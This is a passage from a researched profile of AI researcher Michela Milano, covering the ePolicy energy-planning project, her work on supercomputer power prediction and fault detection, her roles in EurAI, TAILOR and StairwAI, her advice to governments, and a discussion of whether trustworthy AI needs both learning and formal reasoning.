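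The other parts were less advanced. In May 2014, seven months before the project ended, Gavanelli and colleagues wrote that the final application would include opinion mining, social simulation and subsidy design, but they reported only preliminary work on connecting the last two to the planner. The project's final list of publications, in the ePolicy Consortium's *Periodic report on user community involvement and dissemination V3* (2014), includes research on why Italian households install solar panels and on simulated incentives for renewable energy. The European Commission's *ePolicy launches platform designed to support policy-makers in their decision making processes* (March 2015) announced a platform with several working modules.

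Reviewers rated the e-POLICY project "Excellent", according to *Project e-POLICY rated Excellent in final evaluation* (2015) by INESC TEC, one of the project's partners. The rating means the project met its technical goals. Testing its value to governments would be harder, and might involve comparing the simulated response to a subsidy with the real one.

### Did governments keep using it?

The University of Bologna's undated article *ePolicy project* reports that the governments of Emilia-Romagna and Piedmont had adopted the model, and that a partnership with the Scottish Government was close to completion. Its example for Emilia-Romagna is the 2011–2013 plan. The regional assembly passed its resolution on that plan two months before ePolicy started, so the region must have used the earlier prototype, not the platform that the project later built. The claim about Piedmont is harder to check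 because the article gives no date and names no plan.

There is no clear sign of a follow-up in 2025 or 2026. Milano's profile on the website of Fondazione Bruno Kessler, where she now directs a research centre, links to articles from those years about farming, digital skills and compliance with AI rules, but none about regional energy planning. These are news articles, not a full list of projects, so they don't rule out further work.

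Evidence about use is often weak in this field. *Translating the promise of Artificial Intelligence into practice* (2024), a research summary from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, found high expectations of AI in policymaking but much less evidence of how officials use it or what results they get.

### Supercomputers

Milano's group also worked on the energy use of supercomputers. If operators can predict how much power each job will need, they can schedule jobs to keep total power within a limit. For example, if the limit is 100 kilowatts and three jobs need 60, 50 and 40 kilowatts, they can run the first and third together and the second afterwards.

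According to Milano, the team's paper on this problem, "Predictive Modeling for Job Power Consumption in HPC Systems", won the 2016 Gauss Award. The German national supercomputing centres give the award for outstanding research on large-scale computing, so it doesn't show how much electricity the method saved.

In *Power Consumption Modeling and Prediction in a Hybrid CPU-GPU-MIC Supercomputer*, Sîrbu and Babaoglu (2016) built a model for each user of Eurora, a machine at Italy's largest data centre, and got good predictions for more than 80% of users. This gives some idea of how predictable jobs are, but Milano was not involved, so it does not measure the accuracy of her team's method.

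The group also developed a method for detecting faults in the D.A.V.I.D.E. supercomputer, described in *Anomaly Detection using Autoencoders in High Performance Computing Systems* (2018). It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The team trained it on measurements from healthy computing nodes, such as workload, temperature and power consumption. The autoencoder learned how these normally vary together, so it makes larger errors when reproducing unusual data, and a large error may indicate a fault. For instance, a node that draws 300 watts may be normal when busy but faulty when idle, which an alarm based on power consumption alone would miss.

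*Online Anomaly Detection in HPC Systems* (2019) explains the main advantage of the method. The network needs to learn only normal behaviour, so operators don't need a large collection of past failures to train it. However, a large error does not identify the fault, and a healthy node running an unfamiliar type of job could also trigger an alarm. In the 2018 paper, the team planned to test the method on more kinds of anomaly and extend it to tell them apart.

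## What did Milano do in EurAI, TAILOR and other European AI initiatives?

Milano represented AI researchers as deputy president of EurAI, led Bologna's teams in several EU research projects, and advised governments on AI strategy and research funding. In TAILOR, the EU-funded network on trustworthy AI, she led the Bologna team and was one of two main authors of the first draft of the research roadmap. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden coordinated the network. Milano coordinated a smaller EU project, StairwAI, which tried to help small companies find AI tools.

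### Deputy president of EurAI

EurAI is an umbrella body for national AI associations, 25 of them by Milano's count. It promotes AI research and teaching, and sponsors the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI). It has no power to regulate AI, but its president and deputy president represent it in policy discussions. Milano was deputy president from 19 July 2018 to 11 January 2021, according to her CV. Part of the job was explaining EU policy to outsiders. *European AI Strategy*, her 2019 slide deck, presents the European Commission's plans to invest €1.5 billion in AI from 2018 to 2020 and to connect research centres across Europe.

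The CV lists work on two documents during this term. One, a research agenda for the EU's partnership on AI, data and robotics, came out in September 2020. The other, *The European Artificial Intelligence Landscape*, came out on 18 April 2018, three months before the term began. Milano may have worked on it before taking office, or the CV may give the wrong starting date.

*Towards trustworthy AI and an autonomous Europe*, a 2020 interview from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, credits Milano with a "central role" in the Commission's work on trustworthy AI. The center was about to host her as a speaker, and the description is probably too generous. A group of 52 experts wrote the EU's guidelines, with EurAI's president, Barry O'Sullivan, as one of its vice-chairs. Milano's CV lists her advisory posts in detail but does not include membership of that group. She may still have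 contributed through EurAI.

In 2021 EurAI made Milano a fellow, an honour that she describes as going to the top 3% of AI researchers in Europe. The fellowship is an award rather than a post, so a current profile can call her a EurAI fellow but not its deputy president. She has stayed involved in EurAI's conference, ECAI, which Bologna hosted in October 2025. The University of Bologna lists her as one of the eight editors of the proceedings, which run to more than 5,500 pages.

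### How TAILOR worked

In March 2020 the European Commission selected four networks of AI research centres through its ICT-48 funding call. The networks and a project to coordinate them had a total budget of €50 million, according to Linköping University (2020). One of them, TAILOR, covered the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI. The other networks were AI4Media (AI and the media), ELISE (machine learning) and HumanE-AI-Net (AI that improves human intelligence).

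More than 130 universities and other organisations applied to join TAILOR. Heintz's team chose 55 partners from 20 countries, mostly research centres but also companies such as Bosch and Volkswagen. About 100 other laboratories joined more loosely as network members.

The University of Bologna names Milano as its team leader and puts the EU's total contribution at €12 million. Milano's CV lists Bologna's budget as €279,653. That is about 2% of the total and slightly more than an equal share among the partners, so Bologna's funding was fairly typical.

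The university also gives August 2023 as the end date, which looks outdated. *TAILOR*, a project record from another partner, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), gives 31 August 2024. The later date fits better with AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*, which lists a final application deadline in April 2024.

TAILOR had five research programmes:

- **Trustworthiness:** how to make AI explainable, safe, fair, accountable, sustainable and respectful of privacy.
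- **Combining methods:** how to join learned models with logic, constraints and optimisation. Milano's work on empirical model learning belongs here.
- **Acting:** how a robot or program can plan, learn from the results and stay within safe limits.
- **Social settings:** how AI systems can negotiate and cooperate with people and with one another.
- **Automated AI:** how software can choose and adjust AI methods for people who aren't specialists.

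The connectivity fund paid for joint projects and long research visits. It was open to AI researchers across Europe and was meant to connect TAILOR's laboratories with others.

By February 2022, 18 months after it started, TAILOR had produced more than 100 scientific articles, of which "more than 14", or roughly one in seven, had authors from at least two partners, according to the project summary on CORDIS. This is a low share for a network meant to encourage collaboration, although the pandemic had prevented travel throughout and joint papers take time. TAILOR and the other ICT-48 networks also founded the International AI Doctoral Academy, which shares courses and expertise among PhD students.

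Another main output was TAILOR's *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, a reference work that the network planned to publish in two versions.

### The roadmap

Milano's best-documented work in TAILOR was on its *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, which sets out research on trustworthy AI for 2022–2030. Bologna led its writing. Milano's CV lists her only as a member of the editorial group, but the AI-on-Demand Platform's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022) names her and Marc Schoenauer as the first draft's main authors.

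The team first sent a questionnaire to the leaders of TAILOR's research programmes, but it brought in too little material. They then collected ideas through workshops inside each programme and three larger workshops on government, transport and healthcare, held with industry and public bodies. More than 80 people discussed the draft in February 2022.

For each aspect of trustworthiness, the roadmap calls for methods to check whether an existing system complies with the guidelines, to repair it if it doesn't, and to design a compliant system from the start. For a hiring tool, the check might be to compare how often it rejects equally qualified older and younger applicants. The repair might be to retrain the tool under a fairness constraint, as Milano's group did with its income and crime models. A new tool could have the constraint from the beginning.

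One long-term goal is "adjustable autonomy", the ability of an AI system to recognise when it should ask a person to decide. A robot that can't press a lift button can already ask for help. The roadmap proposes that systems also ask when they could carry out an action but there is reason to think it unethical. This is much harder because the system must first recognise the ethical problem.

The recommendations are divided into short-term and long-term, but have no budgets, deadlines or measures of success. The editors acknowledged that the priorities and timing needed more work and promised a second version. They cited empirical model learning as evidence that solvers and learned models should be closely integrated. The technical case for integration is reasonable, but Milano helped invent the method, so the recommendation is not an independent endorsement of her research.

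In September 2022 Linköping University (2022) presented the roadmap as a guide for research funders and decision-makers. More than two years later, after TAILOR had ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still described the document as the first version. The roadmap may have had a successor under another name, since a mirrored copy of the project's home page, TAILOR's *A Network of Research Excellence Centres*, also lists a joint strategic research agenda.

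The EU has continued to fund similar work. The European Commission's *New Projects in AI, Data and Robotics 2024 Edition* (2025) lists dAIEDGE, ELIAS and ENFIELD as newer projects in its network of AI excellence centres. In June 2026 HaDEA, the EU agency that manages many of these grants, published *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI*, which covers systems that act as agents or combine text with other media. It is hard to tell how much the roadmap influenced these funding decisions, because trustworthy AI was already EU policy when TAILOR began.

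### AI4EU, HumanE-AI-Net and StairwAI

Milano's CV gives these roles and budgets for Bologna in the main European AI networks and platform projects:

| Project | Years | Bologna's role | Bologna's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4EU | 2019–2022 | Partner | €290,393 |
| TAILOR | 2020–2024 | Partner | €279,653 |
| HumanE-AI-Net | 2020–2024 | Partner | €100,000 |
| StairwAI | 2021–2023 | Coordinator | €2,497,727 |

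AI4EU built the AI-on-demand platform, a website meant to bring together AI tools, datasets, courses and experts from across Europe. Small companies without AI specialists found it hard to use. For example, a bakery that wants to waste less bread may not know it needs a demand forecasting model, so a searchable list of models is not much help.

StairwAI was meant to solve this problem. According to CORDIS's *Building a stairway to AI*, the project developed a multilingual chatbot that asks about a company's needs and technical level. A matching service then suggests suitable tools. Another service recommends hardware and a provider, which is much the same problem Milano's group tackled with HADA. StairwAI also offered small companies up to €60,000 to study and try out an AI system with help from experts.

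Milano told CORDIS that the StairwAI project had built "the first step" from a company's problem to the right solution. According to the same article, small companies were harder to engage than expected. The article gives no figures for how many of them found a useful tool through the platform or kept using it, so it doesn't show whether StairwAI worked.

The EU contributed €5,116,631.25 to the whole project, according to the University of Bologna. The EU's CORDIS record, *Stairway to AI*, lists Bologna's share as €2,457,402.83, about €40,000 less than the figure in Milano's CV. A budget revision could easily explain such a small gap.

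The comparison also helps explain why the CV's budgets for StairwAI and FAIR end in the same six digits. If someone had copied those digits from the FAIR row into the StairwAI row, the StairwAI budget would have had only about an 8% chance of coming this close to the EU's number. So if one of the rows contains a copying error, it is more likely to be the FAIR row.

### Advising governments

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research funding programme, and its Cluster 4 covers digital technology, industry and space. The European Commission negotiates the cluster's research topics and budgets with a committee of national delegations. According to her 2024 CV, Milano is one of three main experts in the Italian delegation. She reads the Commission's drafts, gathers opinions from Italian researchers and companies, and sends back comments. The CV gives two start dates for this role, 2019 and April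 2020.

Milano also helped write documents intended to influence EU funding. In 2020 she edited AI4EU's research agenda and joined the editorial team for the third agenda of the AI, Data and Robotics partnership, which connects the European Commission with companies and researchers. Adra (2024), the association that represents the partnership's private side, has since published a fourth agenda.

The three documents are not independent, because the TAILOR roadmap's editors began by analysing earlier agendas, including the two Milano had worked on in 2020. If all three recommend the same line of research, that is weaker evidence of a consensus than if three separate groups had recommended it.

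Writing agendas and advising on funding while leading teams that depend on grants is also a possible conflict of interest. This is common in research policy, because governments need advice from people who know the subject, and these records contain no sign that Milano broke any rules. Horizon 2020, the previous EU programme, funded AI4EU, TAILOR and StairwAI, so Milano's committee did not decide on their funding. Still, researchers tend to think their own field deserves more money, and readers of the agendas should take this into account.

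In Italy, the Ministry of Economic Development led the 2019 strategy group, and three ministries shared responsibility for the group that prepared the government's AI programme in 2021. Between these two projects, Milano worked on the AI part of Italy's national research plan for 2021–2027. All three documents were joint work, so her membership doesn't show which proposals were hers.

### Milano's public views

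In her October 2020 FCAI interview, two years before ChatGPT was released, Milano argued that Europe should develop its own AI and protect people's privacy. She thought Europe had strong universities and a good mix of companies, but too little investment. American companies were buying its successful start-ups, she said, and researchers were leaving for better pay.

TAILOR's roadmap made a similar case for Europe's strength, noting that Europe published 170,800 AI papers from 1998 to 2017, compared with 135,000 from China and 106,600 from the United States. But the number of papers is weak evidence of who can build and sell the best systems. By October 2025, *The Future of AI in Europe and Beyond* (2025), the announcement for a EurAI panel at ECAI 2025 in Bologna, described Europe as still behind both countries despite large investments. Milano's worry about dependence on foreign technology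 has therefore held up better than the hope that good research would be enough to prevent it.

She also told FCAI that many AI systems "simply work" without anyone fully understanding why, and that people need to be able to understand them. How much explanation people need depends on the use. Experts at TAILOR's healthcare workshop thought that unexplained models could be useful in genetics research, but that doctors treating patients needed systems that could explain their results.

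Another concern was that a model can easily learn that two things occur together, but a decision-maker needs to know whether one causes the other. Suppose a shop runs promotions every December and sells more that month. A model trained on its records may overestimate the effect of the promotions by including sales that Christmas would have brought anyway, and an optimiser that relies on this model will then allocate too much money to promotions. TAILOR's roadmap lists such hidden causes as a major unsolved problem, along with the difficulty of finding causal links among thousands of variables.

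Milano's answer was partly to have AI systems learn how human experts solve problems and combine this knowledge with data. She wanted the systems to support experts instead of replacing them. Her group's energy planning program worked this way. The approach also carries over the experts' mistakes, as the error in that program's original ratings showed.

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Milano gave a talk in Bologna on AI's opportunities and risks. In her slides, which carry the University of Bologna's name, she described ChatGPT as able to converse at a human level and asked whether the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, is now out of date.

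### Does trustworthy AI need both learning and reasoning?

*AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*, the CORDIS description of the TAILOR project, claims that trustworthy AI can be achieved only by integrating learning, optimisation and reasoning (here, drawing conclusions from explicit rules), and that no single approach "will be sufficient on its own".

The 2022 roadmap applied this idea to language models. It attributed some of their incoherent answers to a lack of integration with formal systems for representing knowledge, which left them unable to perform "even very simple deductions". Many people contributed to the roadmap, so this may not be Milano's own wording or opinion.

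That diagnosis is now wrong. Large language models write proofs for difficult mathematical problems, including some that had been open for decades, and they learned to do this through training, without a separate logic module. This counts against TAILOR's premise if that premise is about what AI can do.

But mathematics gives some support to the premise about trust. A language model can also write a convincing proof that is wrong, so mathematicians often use Lean, a formal reasoning system that checks each step against fixed logical rules. If a model claims to have proved something for every whole number but has skipped zero, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive the explanation is. When Lean accepts a proof that a learned model found, people have a strong reason to believe it.

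It is debatable whether this is the integration that TAILOR had in mind. Lean works outside the model and checks its answer regardless of how the model found it. Some of the research that the roadmap recommends would instead build logical rules into neural networks, and the success of external checking is much weaker evidence for that approach. The roadmap left open whether learning and reasoning should share one representation or keep separate ones.

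Formal checking also works only when someone can state exactly what counts as correct. Even in mathematics, a person has to check that the statement given to Lean is the one they meant to prove. In energy planning, a solver can guarantee that a plan stays within its budget, but not that the experts have rated the pollution from biomass correctly.

The claim that integration is the only way to trustworthy AI is too strong. A hospital could test a purely learned scan reader on thousands of patients with known diagnoses, monitor its errors and have a doctor review the doubtful cases. That could give the hospital good reason to rely on the system for similar patients, even if nobody has formally proved anything about it.
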